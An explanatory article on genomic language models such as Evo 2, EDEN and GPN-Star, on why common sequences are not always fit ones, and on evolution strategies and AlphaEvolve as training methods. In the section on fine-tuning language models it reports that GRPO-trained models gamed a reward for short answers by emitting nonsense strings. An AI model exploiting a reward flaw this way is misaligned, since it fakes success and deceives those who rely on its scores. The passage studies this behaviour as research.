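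This is good evidence that the model didn't just memorise sequences. It is weaker evidence about how the model makes its predictions, because the team found the features by searching for ones that were more active in DNA with a known label. A feature that matches no known concept would be hard to find this way, and a feature can be active at exon boundaries without affecting the output much.

According to Arc Institute, Breslow and colleagues found that Evo 2 can also pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, as chatbots do, and that it did better than similarly sized language models from the Qwen3 family. This ability has little to do with biology, and researchers had assumed that it depended on properties of human language. Training on long, structured sequences may be enough to produce it, whatever their source.

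### Writing new DNA

A model that predicts the next letter of DNA can also write DNA by repeatedly picking a letter according to its own probabilities and adding it to the sequence. Brixi and colleagues prompted Evo 2 with parts of the human mitochondrial genome, the small separate genome in the structures that supply a cell with energy. The model wrote 250 versions, each about 16,000 letters long, and software found the right numbers of genes in them. The team also had it write about 600,000 letters in the style of a very small bacterial genome. Nearly 70% of the genes that software identified in this sequence resembled known protein families, compared with 18% for the original Evo. A 330,000-letter sequence based on a yeast chromosome contained recognisable genes, but fewer than the real chromosome does. The team evaluated all of these long sequences by computer, so nobody knows whether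 they could sustain a living cell.

Laboratories have tested shorter designs with more specific goals. Cells pack some stretches of DNA tightly and leave others open, which affects which genes they can use. Evo 2 cannot be instructed to produce a particular pattern, so the team combined it with Enformer and Borzoi, two models that predict the packing from the sequence. Evo 2 generated many pieces of 128 letters, the other models scored them, and the program kept the best and continued from those. The team used this method to write "EVO2" in Morse code, with short and long open stretches as dots and dashes. Collaborators later put such designs into mouse stem cells, and the measured patterns matched the intended ones with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.95, according to Arc Institute. It was harder to design DNA that is more open in one type of human cell than in another, which is a more practical task.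 Four of the 24 designs showed more than a twofold difference.

People had to supply the Morse code goal because evolution never selected for it. Evo 2 generated DNA that resembled natural sequences. When the team replaced its proposals with random letters, the search worked less well, the letter combinations looked unnatural, and the predictors often gave conflicting predictions of what a design would do.

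In bacteria, a gene's position can also help specify what a new gene should do, because genes with related jobs often lie next to each other. Merchant, King and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, used this to design genes with Evo 1.5, a model trained only on the DNA of bacteria, archaea and the viruses and small DNA rings found in them. They gave the model the DNA that normally surrounds a gene with the function they wanted and had it generate a new one, much as engineers can prompt a chatbot by writing the beginning of a document.

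Many bacteria, for instance, carry a gene for a protein that stops their own growth next to a gene for its antidote. Merchant and colleagues prompted the model with a growth-stopping gene, filtered the output with software and tested ten candidate antidotes. Five restored growth. Four of these shared only 21% to 27% of their amino acids with the closest natural protein, and one blocked three different natural growth-stopping proteins. The natural antidote they tested for comparison blocked only one of the three. The team also designed proteins that switch off CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. About 17% of the candidates worked, and two of the best had no significant similarity to any known protein.

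These results are hard to explain as copying. Merchant and colleagues needed fragments of about thirty different natural proteins to piece together either of those two proteins, compared with two to six for natural proteins that do the same job. The model had learned something about which proteins can work in a given place, and could apply it to proteins that had never undergone natural selection. But it also produced repetitive sequences, plausible genes that did nothing, and genes with a different function from the one the team wanted. The approach is limited to jobs that neighbouring genes already do in nature, so it doesn't carry over to most design tasks in animals and plants, whose related genes are usually not neighbours.

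### EDEN and DNA from the wild

Evo 2 learned mostly from species that scientists had already catalogued. Many microbes are missing from those catalogues because they are hard to grow in a laboratory. Researchers can still study them by collecting soil, water or sediment, sequencing all the DNA in the sample together and using software to assemble the pieces into longer fragments. This method, called metagenomics, produced the training data for EDEN, a family of models from the biotechnology company Basecamp Research.

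*Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models* (Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of EDEN with 28 billion parameters. Researchers at Basecamp Research, NVIDIA and several universities trained it on 9.7 trillion letters of DNA from BaseData, Basecamp Research's dataset, which contained more than 10 billion new genes from over a million newly found species. The first stage of training used no human, laboratory or clinical data. Basecamp Research collected the samples under permits and benefit-sharing agreements that cover 28 countries and provide for royalties. However, it owns the dataset, so other researchers can't check it or train their own models on it, which they can do with Evo 2's dataset.

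The laboratory tests of EDEN had very different success rates:

| Designed molecule | Prompt | Share that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Enzymes that insert DNA at a chosen site | Natural bacterial target sites | 53.6% of 176 |
| The same kind of enzyme | Human target sites | 48% |
| Enzymes that use an RNA guide to rearrange DNA | The guide's sequence | 2 of 49 |
| Short proteins that stop bacteria growing | Neighbouring DNA or a tag | 32 of 33 |

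The enzymes that insert DNA are the most impressive case, because doctors could use them to add a healthy copy of a gene to a patient's cells. Natural versions recognise sites in bacterial DNA. Munsamy and colleagues trained EDEN further on millions of pairs of enzymes and target sites, then prompted it with 30 letters from a human gene. It produced at least two working enzymes for each of the 14 human sites they tried. The team had picked human sites that resemble the target of a particular bacterial enzyme. The abstract gives a success rate of 63.2%, but according to the results section, that figure is for short prompts from natural bacterial sites. These tests took place outside cells. In human immune cells, 10 of 20 enzymes designed for a natural site inserted DNA, but the team has not yet determined how often they insert it in the wrong place.

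Much of EDEN's success rate of 32 out of 33 may be due to the separate program that chose which proteins to make. EDEN generated more than 480,000 short proteins, and the team selected from them using a program that predicts whether a protein will stop bacteria growing. The team had earlier used the same program to pick natural proteins from BaseData, and all 34 that they managed to test worked.

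### The synthetic microbiome

EDEN has also come closest to learning from an ecosystem. Munsamy and colleagues trained it further on more than 160,000 DNA fragments from the microbes in a single gut sample. They then prompted it with pieces of typical gut DNA, and it generated over 100,000 sequences of about 10,000 letters each. Software assigned these to 9,067 species. About 99% of the species also occur in other gut samples, and more than 1,500 of them weren't in the training sample.

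Gut microbes often depend on each other, with different species carrying out different steps of the same chemical process, or pathway. The team identified 16 such pathways that are more common in gut samples than elsewhere. All 16 were at least 60% complete in the generated DNA taken as a whole.

This shows that EDEN can write DNA typical of gut microbes, but not that the microbes could live together or even individually, because 10,000 letters is a small fraction of a bacterial genome. Copying the gut sample would probably also have scored well on both measures. In training, EDEN took in at most 8,192 letters at a time, and each fragment normally came from one organism, so the model had no direct information about how many of each species there were, what they ate or which of them competed. In the model of Power and colleagues, the strengths of the interactions between species stored an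 ecosystem's past. EDEN could learn about interactions only through the traces they leave in the genomes of individual species. Munsamy and colleagues accept that the synthetic microbiome still needs to be built and tested.

### Is more evolution better?

Basecamp Research argues that models of this kind need far more evolutionary data. Its main evidence is a comparison of BaseData with the metagenomic part of OpenGenome2, the public dataset behind Evo 2. Munsamy and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 350 billion letters from each source and measured their perplexity, which is the number of equally likely letters that would be as hard to predict as the next letter is for the model. Random guessing gives a perplexity of 4, and a perplexity of 3 corresponds to a loss of about 1.6 bits. Perplexity fell with the amount of computation *C* approximately as

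perplexity ∝ *C*^(−α)

*Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* reports a scaling exponent (α) of 0.058 for BaseData, the company's dataset, and 0.047 for OpenGenome2, which is public. With these exponents, ten times as much computation would reduce perplexity by 12.5% with BaseData and by 10.3% with OpenGenome2. The smallest model did better with OpenGenome2, but larger models did better with BaseData.

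Munsamy and colleagues think the difference arose because BaseData's fragments were longer, averaging about 18,000 letters compared with 4,000 in the public data. They reason that longer fragments let large models learn from how neighbouring genes fit together. If so, the million new species may have had little to do with the result, and longer fragments from familiar species might work just as well. A fairer test of diversity would keep fragment length constant and vary only the number of species.

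In March 2026 Basecamp Research announced the Trillion Gene Atlas, a project to collect much more of this data. The partners include NVIDIA, the AI company Anthropic and two makers of sequencing machines. In a later release, Basecamp Research set a goal of making BaseData 100 times larger within two years. It also describes BaseData as about ten times larger than all public databases combined. That may be true of the number of distinct genes, but it can't be true of the number of letters, since OpenGenome2 alone has 8.8 trillion, nearly as many as EDEN trained on.

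If the trend for BaseData continued, a hundredfold increase in computation would lower a perplexity of 3 to about 2.3. The trend can't continue forever, because many letters in a genome are there only because of drift, and data from other species can't make those fully predictable.

### What the training data leave out

Evo 2 and EDEN have learned constraints on working molecules and genomes: which changes a protein is likely to tolerate, which sequences mark the start and end of a gene, which genes usually occur together, and which enzyme fits which stretch of DNA. The working enzymes and antidotes show that some of this knowledge is accurate enough to use. This knowledge comes only indirectly from selection, because the training data don't include how many descendants any organism had.

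The sequences also don't record where an organism lived, so a likelihood score can't account for the environment. Evo 2, for example, gives the sickle-cell mutation a single score for a given stretch of surrounding DNA, although the mutation's effect depends on whether malaria is present and on the person's other copy of the gene.

The training data also leave out behaviour. Deer mice inherit their species' way of digging burrows, and a model trained on their genomes could learn every DNA letter in which the species differ. But it could not connect any of those letters with burrows, because its data contain no information about them.

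These models can learn even less about an individual animal's experiences, which never enter the DNA it passes on. Selection may have favoured mice that were quick to fear owls, but their genomes hold no record of their encounters with owls.

Engineers could add some of the missing information. BaseData already records the habitat and acidity of many samples, and a model could learn to predict DNA from these conditions, or the reverse. For animals, engineers would need to pair genomes with observations of how the animals develop and behave, but for most species, people have collected far less of this data than DNA.

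## Why is a sequence common in nature not always a fit one?

When researchers use a sequence model to judge a mutation, they assume that a letter is rare because organisms that carried it left fewer descendants. That is often true, but letters also become rare or common for reasons unrelated to fitness, and a model lowers its loss by matching their frequencies whatever the reason.

### Ancestry, mutation and sampling

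Suppose one lineage of lizards carries the letter A at some position, a sister lineage carries G, and the two letters are equally good. The A lineage spreads over a chain of islands and splits into 50 species. The G lineage stays on the mainland and splits into five. The letter never changes again in either lineage, so a database with one genome per species contains A ten times as often as G. A model that matches these data gives A a probability of 0.91 and G 0.09. It therefore scores a change from A to G as ln(0.09/0.91), or −2.3, as if the change were harmful. Yet the 55 genomes reflect only one mutation at this position, so they provide almost no evidence about which letter is better.

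Some mutations also happen more often than others. In mammals, a C followed by a G turns into a T roughly ten times as often as other Cs do, which makes the pair CG rare even where it would be harmless. Genetic drift lets slightly harmful mutations spread, mostly in species with small populations. People also decide which organisms to sequence, so databases contain many genomes of *E. coli* and few or none of most soil microbes. *Modeling Protein Evolution with Generative Models* (Bisardi, Di Bari and colleagues, 2026) describes natural sequences as informative but "evolutionarily biased" samples.

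Shared ancestry can distort a model's test results as well as its training. Consens, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* that it is hard to tell whether a model trained on many species understands a sequence or has memorised a similar one from a related species.

The usual remedy is to give less weight to sequences with many close relatives in the data. If the 50 island species as a group counted as much as the five mainland species, A and G would have equal weight. Zhu and Nishi (2026), in *Evolutionary Curriculum Learning Improves Biological Sequence Modeling*, also changed the order of training, so that a model of a protein family was trained on close relatives together first and more distant ones later. For the cancer gene p53, the AUROC for recognising harmful variants rose from 0.981 to 0.989, but the test included only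 27 harmless variants, so the gain could be due to chance.

Weighting assumes that the island lizards split more often for reasons unrelated to the letter A. If A had helped them survive on new islands, the weights would remove a real effect of selection.

### Why more sequences can't settle the question

Weinstein, Amin and colleagues (2022), in *Non-identifiability and the Blessings of Misspecification in Models of Molecular Fitness*, proved that this problem remains even with unlimited data. They start from an ideal case. If a population evolves for long enough while the fitness of each sequence stays the same, the probability of finding it with sequence *x* settles at

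*p*∞(*x*) = exp(β *f*(*x*)) / *Z*

*f* is the logarithm of fitness, β is a constant that is larger in larger populations, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. This distribution also maximises free fitness when all sequences are equally likely under neutrality, with β equal to 1/*T*. If a database contained independent draws from *p*∞, researchers could calculate differences in fitness directly from the log frequencies of the sequences.

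Real species inherit their sequences from common ancestors, and many haven't had time to become independent of each other. Weinstein and colleagues illustrate this with a trait that drifts at random while selection pulls it towards a best value. The correlation between two species is e^(−*t*/2), where *t* is the total length of time along the branches that connect them, in suitable units. The correlation is 0.61 at *t* = 1 and below 0.01 at *t* = 10. In their simulations, adding more species didn't make the distribution of the trait approach *p*∞, and simulating a new tree with the same best value gave a very different distribution.

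The proof itself is short. It assumes that the order in which the sequences are listed carries no information, which is reasonable when all of them come from organisms alive today. A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti says that an endless list of this kind looks exactly like independent draws from some distribution, *p*₀. One can then define an alternative log-fitness

*f̃*(*x*) = ln *p*₀(*x*) / β

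and imagine a world where this is the true log-fitness and every species has evolved independently for a very long time. That world would produce the same sequences as the real one. For the lizards, the alternative is that A has an advantage of 2.3/β in log-fitness and that the species' shared history doesn't matter. Sequences alone can't rule this out, however many there are.

The theorem applies only when the sequences are the only evidence. A laboratory experiment comparing lizard cells that have A with ones that have G might settle the question. Biologists can also use the fact that all positions in a genome have roughly the same family history. They can estimate the tree from many genes together, then check whether one position has changed less often than positions that seem to have no function. This works only if their assumption about which positions have no function is right.

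### Why a worse model can predict fitness better

Given the theorem, it is surprising that sequence models predict the effects of mutations at all. Weinstein and colleagues argue that the models succeed partly because they are too simple to reproduce the data.

Suppose that no mutation at either of two positions in a sequence affects fitness. The ancestor had AC. In one branch the A became a G, and later, in part of that branch, the C became a T. Today half of the species have AC, a quarter have GC and a quarter have GT. None has AT, because the C became a T only in organisms that already had the G. A perfect model of the data would therefore give AT a probability of zero, as if it were lethal. A crude model that treats the positions separately would multiply the frequency of A (a half) by the frequency of T (a quarter) and give AT a probability of one eighth. The crude model describes the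 data badly, but it correctly treats AT as viable.

The crude model would do worse if the two positions really affected each other. Weinstein and colleagues prove that a simplified model gets closer to *p*∞ than the data are if, roughly, it can describe the effects of fitness better than it can describe the traces of ancestry.

They then tested whether this happens with real proteins. Nobody knows the true distribution of sequences, so they estimated it with BEAR, a very flexible model that approaches any distribution given enough data and also measures how uncertain its estimate is. They compared this estimate with three models already in use, one of which treats every position separately. Each of the three predicted the effects of mutations significantly better than the estimated true distribution in 35 or 36 of 37 sets of laboratory measurements. When they gradually made another model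 more flexible so that it fitted the sequences better, its predictions of fitness usually got worse.

The results for human disease were less one-sided. EVE, the better of the two models tested on 97 disease genes, outperformed the estimated true distribution on 46 genes and did worse on four. The other 47 were inconclusive, probably because most of these genes had only a handful of variants with known effects.

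### What happened when protein models grew

Weinstein and colleagues tested models that learn one protein family at a time. Larger models that learn from all families at once have since shown a similar limit. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared different sizes of the same models on 154 laboratory experiments. Among the ESM2 models, the version with 650 million parameters predicted the effects of mutations better than those with 3 billion and 15 billion. A 3-billion-parameter version of xTrimoPGLM also did better than the 100-billion-parameter one. The larger models were still better at predicting the sequences themselves.

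Hou and colleagues trace the decline to overconfidence. If a model gives the natural amino acid at a position a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest equally among the other nineteen, every mutation there scores −7.5. If it does this at nearly every position, its scores no longer show which positions matter. In experiments on PTEN, a protein that helps prevent tumours, about 20% of mutations were harmful. The smallest ESM2 model predicted that most mutations have little effect, and the largest predicted that most are harmful. A version with 150 million parameters came closest, with a correlation of 0.55 between its ranking of mutations and their measured effects on cell growth, compared with less than 0.3 for the smallest and largest models.

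Across many kinds of model, predictions were best when the model gave the natural amino acids an average probability of about 0.3. Chance differences in training can move a protein away from this value. Five copies of ESM1v differed only in their random starting points and similar details, but one gave the amino acids of the protein Mafg a typical probability of 0.33 and another gave them 0.10.

Overconfidence seems to be a separate problem from ancestry. Hou and colleagues found that the decline didn't come from proteins with too many relatives in the training data. A shortage of data explains some of the decline. *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets* notes that the larger ESM2 models weren't given more data to match their size. In *ProteomeLM*, a model of whole sets of proteins, even the loss stopped improving at the largest size,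 which had 328 million parameters for 160 million training proteins. But a shortage of data is unlikely to be the full explanation. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* describes how ProGen3's developers worked out how to balance size against data before training a version with 46 billion parameters. The versions with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters still predicted fitness better.

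Once researchers add laboratory measurements, however, larger versions of ProGen3 tend to do better than smaller ones, according to Hou and colleagues. *The DNA dialect*, a review, describes a "scaling wall" for protein models without labels, but reports that a 100-billion-parameter model did best when researchers trained it further or trained a classifier on its internal activity. *GENEB* (2026) compared 40 DNA models on 100 tasks and found that larger ones did significantly better in 11 of 13 categories, although several large models fell behind smaller ones. A classifier trained on Evo 2's internal activity also recognised harmful BRCA1 variants better than the model's likelihood did. Large models therefore seem to learn more about biology than their likelihoods reflect.

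### GPN-Star

An obvious solution for a model that can't tell relatives from independent cases is to give it the family tree. *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* (Ye, Benegas and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2026) does this for the human genome. The model takes in an alignment, which places the matching stretches of many species' genomes under one another. During training it predicts hidden letters from the letters around them and from the same stretch in other species. It first pools close relatives into groups, so fifty near-identical island lizards could enter as a single group, and then weighs each group according to its distance on the tree.

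Ye and colleagues also correct for mutation rates. They estimate how the model scores each kind of mutation at places in the genome where it almost certainly does no harm, and use this to adjust the other scores. If a mutation in a gene scores −2.5 and the same kind of mutation averages −2 at harmless places, the difference of −0.5 is the part that suggests selection. The correction improved results on most of their tests.

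The largest GPN-Star models have 200 million parameters, and each trained for several days on eight A100 chips. Evo 2 has 200 times as many parameters and trained for several months on more than 2,000 H100s, a faster chip. Ye and colleagues trained separate versions on vertebrates, mammals and primates, and compared the best one in each test with other models:

| Test | Best version | Result |
|---|---|---|
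| Harmful changes to proteins in ClinVar | Vertebrate | Ahead of Evo 2, level with the protein model ESM-1b |
| Changes to proteins that are frequent in tumours | Vertebrate | Well ahead of all competitors |
| Laboratory measurements on 31 human proteins | Vertebrate | Ahead of Evo 2, slightly behind protein models |
| Disease variants outside protein-coding DNA | Mammal | Ahead of all competitors |
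| Variants outside protein-coding DNA that probably affect 83 human traits | Mammal | Ahead of all competitors; Evo 2 was of limited use |

AlphaMissense and PrimateAI-3D did better than GPN-Star on ClinVar, but they had trained on how common each variant is among people, which laboratories also use to decide which variants to label harmless. After Ye and colleagues adjusted GPN-Star's scores for how common each variant is, it overtook PrimateAI-3D and came close to AlphaMissense. In a study of 161,822 people, adding GPN-Star's scores to an existing method raised the average number of genes it linked to traits such as body measurements or blood levels from 383 to 402.

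Some of this success comes from the alignment, but the new design also made a difference, since GPN-Star consistently beat GPN-MSA, an older model that used the same vertebrate alignment. Relying on an alignment also has drawbacks. GPN-Star needs one for every stretch it scores, is less suitable for insertions and deletions, and can't replace Evo 2 for writing DNA. It also takes in only short stretches. *RAGenome* (Marin, Antoniadis and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limit with a related model that handles stretches 100 times as long.

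The three versions also show that a longer evolutionary history isn't always better. The vertebrate version did best on changes to proteins, many of which do the same job in fish as in people. The mammal version did better on DNA that switches genes on and off, which evolves faster. The primate version did best on the common variants that contribute to differences between people in 106 traits. If a stretch of regulatory DNA arose only in primates, fish and mice never had it, so their genomes can't show which of its letters matter. Selection also depends on the environment and on the rest of the genome, and both have changed since humans and fish had a common ancestor.

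### When more data help

Collecting more genomes may still be worthwhile, because the evidence on data is more favourable than the evidence on model size. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) compared fourteen copies of one small model, each trained on a different year's version of a public protein database, from 2011 to 2024. It found no sign that the models had reached a limit. However, predictions got worse between 2018 and 2021, while the database grew by a billion sequences, and new entries were increasingly similar to old ones.

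For one well-studied protein, β-lactamase, the correlation with experiments rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6 over the period. The correlation generally improved more for proteins with many varied relatives in the database than for those with few. *The Dayhoff Atlas* (Yang, Alamdari and colleagues, 2025) reports that more diverse sequences improve protein design. EDEN's perplexity also fell faster with Basecamp Research's data than with public data, though fragment length may explain the difference.

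The two sets of findings are compatible. A new genome helps if its lineage has faced the same problem separately for long enough. A near-copy of a genome already in the database adds little, and a bacterial genome gives no information about a genetic switch that only primates have. Ten thousand well-chosen mammal genomes could therefore be more useful for human genetics than a million new microbial ones, though the microbial genomes would be more useful for designing bacterial enzymes.

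A small number of measurements can make up for a great deal of sequence data. The best of Spinner and colleagues' models reached an average correlation of 0.38 without training on any measurements. Training a simple predictor on top with a tenth of each protein's measurements raised the correlation on the rest to 0.52. Some of this gain may come from training on other mutations at the same positions.

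### Fitness and human health

Even a model that measured selection perfectly would not measure a variant's effect on health. Ye and colleagues say that GPN-Star's scores reflect evolutionary constraint over a given period rather than how likely a variant is to cause disease. Constraint and disease risk differ most for diseases that begin late in life.

A deadly variant lowers its carriers' fitness by roughly the share of them it kills, multiplied by the share of their reproduction that still lay ahead. If it kills 10% of carriers in infancy, it lowers their fitness by 10%. If it kills 10% at an age when only one in 10,000 of their children is still to be born, it lowers their fitness by 0.001%. In a population of 10,000, that reduction is below the drift barrier, so chance largely decides whether the variant spreads. The reduction is somewhat larger when parents and grandparents help to raise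 children, but selection against the late-acting variant is still much weaker than against the early one, even though both kill just as many people.

The variant APOE ε4, the best-known genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, is the ancestral form of its gene. The disease usually begins after 65. A model that compares species would be unlikely to mark ε4 as harmful. G. C. Williams proposed in 1957 that selection can even favour a variant that causes disease in old age if it helps its carriers have more children when they are young.

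Sequence models can still detect many variants that cause disease late in life, because the same damage to a gene often has earlier effects. BRCA1 helps cells repair DNA throughout life, and mouse embryos without a working copy die before birth. Evo 2 can therefore detect that a variant breaks the gene, even though many of the resulting cancers appear after people have had children.

Drug makers want some properties that natural selection didn't favour because antibodies in the blood don't need them, such as staying usable in a vial for two years. *Fitness Landscape for Antibodies 2* found that protein models couldn't consistently predict the properties that make an antibody practical as a medicine, and that larger models were no better at predicting whether antibodies clump together or how they behave in the body.

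It also matters whose fitness a model measures. Bacteria use β-lactamase, the enzyme on which Spinner and colleagues' models improved so much, to destroy penicillin. A mutation that makes the enzyme work better can help the bacteria survive treatment and leave the patient worse off.

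## Can selection be run as a training method for AI?

Genomes hold the results of selection, but no record of which organisms outcompeted which, or why. Engineers can avoid this problem by running selection on a computer, with programs or neural networks in place of organisms. They can then test every candidate, and they also have to decide what counts as doing well.

### How an evolutionary algorithm works

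Suppose an engineer wants a legged robot to walk, and a list of numbers controls its joints. The engineer starts with 100 random lists, tries each one in a simulator and measures how far the robot gets before it falls. A program keeps the 20 lists that took the robot farthest, makes five copies of each, changes a few numbers in every copy at random, and tests the new 100. Many versions of this method also combine two of the kept lists, taking some numbers from one and the rest from the other. After hundreds of rounds the robot may walk well, although the program contains no instructions for walking.

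This is an evolutionary algorithm, and the distance is its fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares selection by a fitness function to horse breeding. It contrasts this with open-ended digital evolution, in which small programs compete for memory and processor time, and those that copy themselves faster become more common. Engineers mostly use fitness functions, while researchers use open-ended evolution to study how evolution works.

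An evolutionary algorithm needs only a score for each candidate, so it can handle problems where gradient descent has no slope to follow, such as finding a program that passes a test. But the score doesn't show which of a candidate's parameters helped, and the same limitation slows natural selection.

### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy learns from the candidates that did badly as well as from those that did well. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks at OpenAI with a simple version:

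1. Make many copies of the network.
2. Add a small random amount to every parameter of each copy.
3. Run each copy on the task and record its score.
4. Average the random amounts, weighting each copy's by its score, and move the original network's parameters in that direction.
5. Discard the copies and start again.

The direction of the move is an estimate of

(1/σ) · E[*f*(θ + σε) ε]

Here θ stands for the parameters, *f* is the score, ε is a list of random numbers from a bell curve (one per parameter), σ sets the size of the changes, and E is the average over all possible ε. For example, a network with one parameter might score 5. With σ = 0.1, setting ε to 1 raises the parameter by 0.1 and gives a score of 5.3, and setting ε to −1 lowers it by 0.1 and gives 4.7. The average of 5.3 × 1 and 4.7 × (−1) is 0.3, and dividing by σ gives the slope, 3. In general, the formula gives the slope of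 a slightly blurred version of the score. A score that jumps from "fail" to "pass" is flat almost everywhere, but its blurred version slopes near the jump.

With many parameters, the estimate becomes very noisy. Each copy changes all its parameters at once and returns a single score, so the effects of all the other parameters obscure the effect of any one. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate the error for a score that changes in a straight line. If *G* is the true gradient (the list of all the slopes), |*G*| is its length, *d* is the number of parameters, and *N* pairs of copies receive opposite changes, then

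average squared error = (*d* + 1)/*N* × |*G*|²

With a million parameters and 1,000 pairs, the error is about 32 times as long as the gradient. It takes a million pairs to make them equally long.

Gradient descent uses backpropagation to calculate slopes in a neural network. Backpropagation avoids this noise because it calculates the slopes from the network's formula. It runs the network forwards, then works back from the output layer by layer, calculating how much each parameter contributed to the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass and gives the exact slope of every parameter for that batch of data, whether the network has a thousand parameters or a trillion.

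Most of the noise in evolution strategies may do little harm. Under the same straight-line assumption, 30 pairs are enough to estimate the slope in the true uphill direction to within about a quarter of its true value, however many parameters there are. The rest of the error moves the network in directions that don't affect the score. Salimans and colleagues argue that the difficulty depends on the problem rather than the size of the network, since duplicating a model's inputs and parameters makes it larger without making the problem harder.

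Evolution strategies are also easy to run on many processors at once. If every processor has the same list of random numbers in advance, they need to exchange only scores. With 1,440 processors, Salimans and colleagues took under ten minutes to train a simulated humanoid to walk. On most Atari video games, their method needed three to ten times as much data as A3C, an established gradient-based method, to match its results. With about the same amount of computation, it did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28.

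### Fine-tuning language models

Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that evolution strategies couldn't handle the billions of parameters in a language model. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tried them on models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 copies of the model per round. The task was Countdown, which involves combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

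They compared the results with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and backpropagation makes the better ones more likely. Each reward applies to a whole answer, which makes it hard to tell which of its hundreds of words deserve the credit. GRPO's estimates are also noisy. Salimans and colleagues show that this kind of noise grows with the number of actions, but the noise in an evolution strategy does not.

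Qiu and colleagues found that evolution strategies beat GRPO on all seven models they tested. A 7-billion-parameter model rose from 31% to 67%, compared with 54% at best for GRPO. But Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two of the same models and got a different answer:

| Accuracy on Countdown | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
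|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

Abdi and colleagues got far better results from GRPO than Qiu and colleagues had. Much of GRPO's original deficit therefore probably came from Qiu and colleagues' setup. Across four tasks and both models, Abdi and colleagues found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons, usually by a few points.

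Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, tested a 4-billion-parameter model and found evolution strategies slightly ahead on all four of their tasks after 300 rounds. They also measured how far training had moved the parameters. If the changes were nothing but a random walk, the distance would be about

α × √(*dT*/*N*)

where α is the step size, *T* is the number of rounds and *N* is the number of copies. With their settings (α = 0.00075, *N* = 30 and 100 rounds on each task), this predicts a distance of 87 after one task and 173 after four. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0, while GRPO moved the parameters by only 1.0 and 1.8. Almost all of the movement was therefore random, and the part that improved the score was tiny by comparison.

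Weight changes that don't affect performance on Countdown may affect other abilities. After training on four tasks, the evolved model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's rose slightly. Abdi and colleagues saw accuracy on an older task fall by about 10% in a model that had almost stopped improving on the new one. Larger populations reduce this drift in the weights, and stopping early limits it.

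Models trained with evolution strategies may be less likely to exploit flaws in their reward. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers without checking whether the answers were right. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless the training included a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model. Models trained with an evolution strategy produced none, even without a penalty. They suggest that this is because an evolution strategy rewards a whole neighbourhood of similar models, and a trick that works for one model often fails for its neighbours. The result comes from one simple task, so it can't show that evolution strategies prevent such tricks in general.

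EGGROLL, a method that Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made larger populations practical. A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, an ordinary evolution strategy needs almost 17 million random numbers per copy of the model. EGGROLL needs only 8,192, one for each row and column, and multiplies an entry's row number by its column number to get the change to that entry. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that this shortcut adds only 0.098% to the noise for a table of this size. EGGROLL raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 13% to 30% after 12 hours on 32 chips.

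Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch with populations of up to 1,048,576. Its loss was 3.40 bits per character, against 3.58 for a model trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step. The evolved model used only whole numbers and had a different design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Training it also took about 180 times as many chip-hours. Evolution strategies are therefore a viable way to adjust a model that already works, but they need much more computation than backpropagation to train one from scratch.

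### Programs that language models rewrite

A random change to a computer program usually breaks it. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to produce mutations instead. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, code that scores programs. AlphaEvolve picks programs from its database and has a language model modify them. It runs and scores the results, and adds the best working ones to the database. To keep the population varied, it can divide the programs into "islands" that evolve separately.

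Only the programs evolve during this process; the language model itself doesn't learn, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out. The mutations are also far from random, because the model was trained on a great deal of code and can often predict which changes might help. AlphaEvolve is therefore closer to engineers revising code and keeping their best drafts than to bacteria evolving through random mutation.

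AlphaEvolve has produced useful results. DeepMind's original report described a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Digital Today lists newer results from DeepMind's first-year review, including 30% fewer errors in detecting DNA variants and twice the training speed for large models at the payments company Klarna. Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026, according to Beyer (2026).

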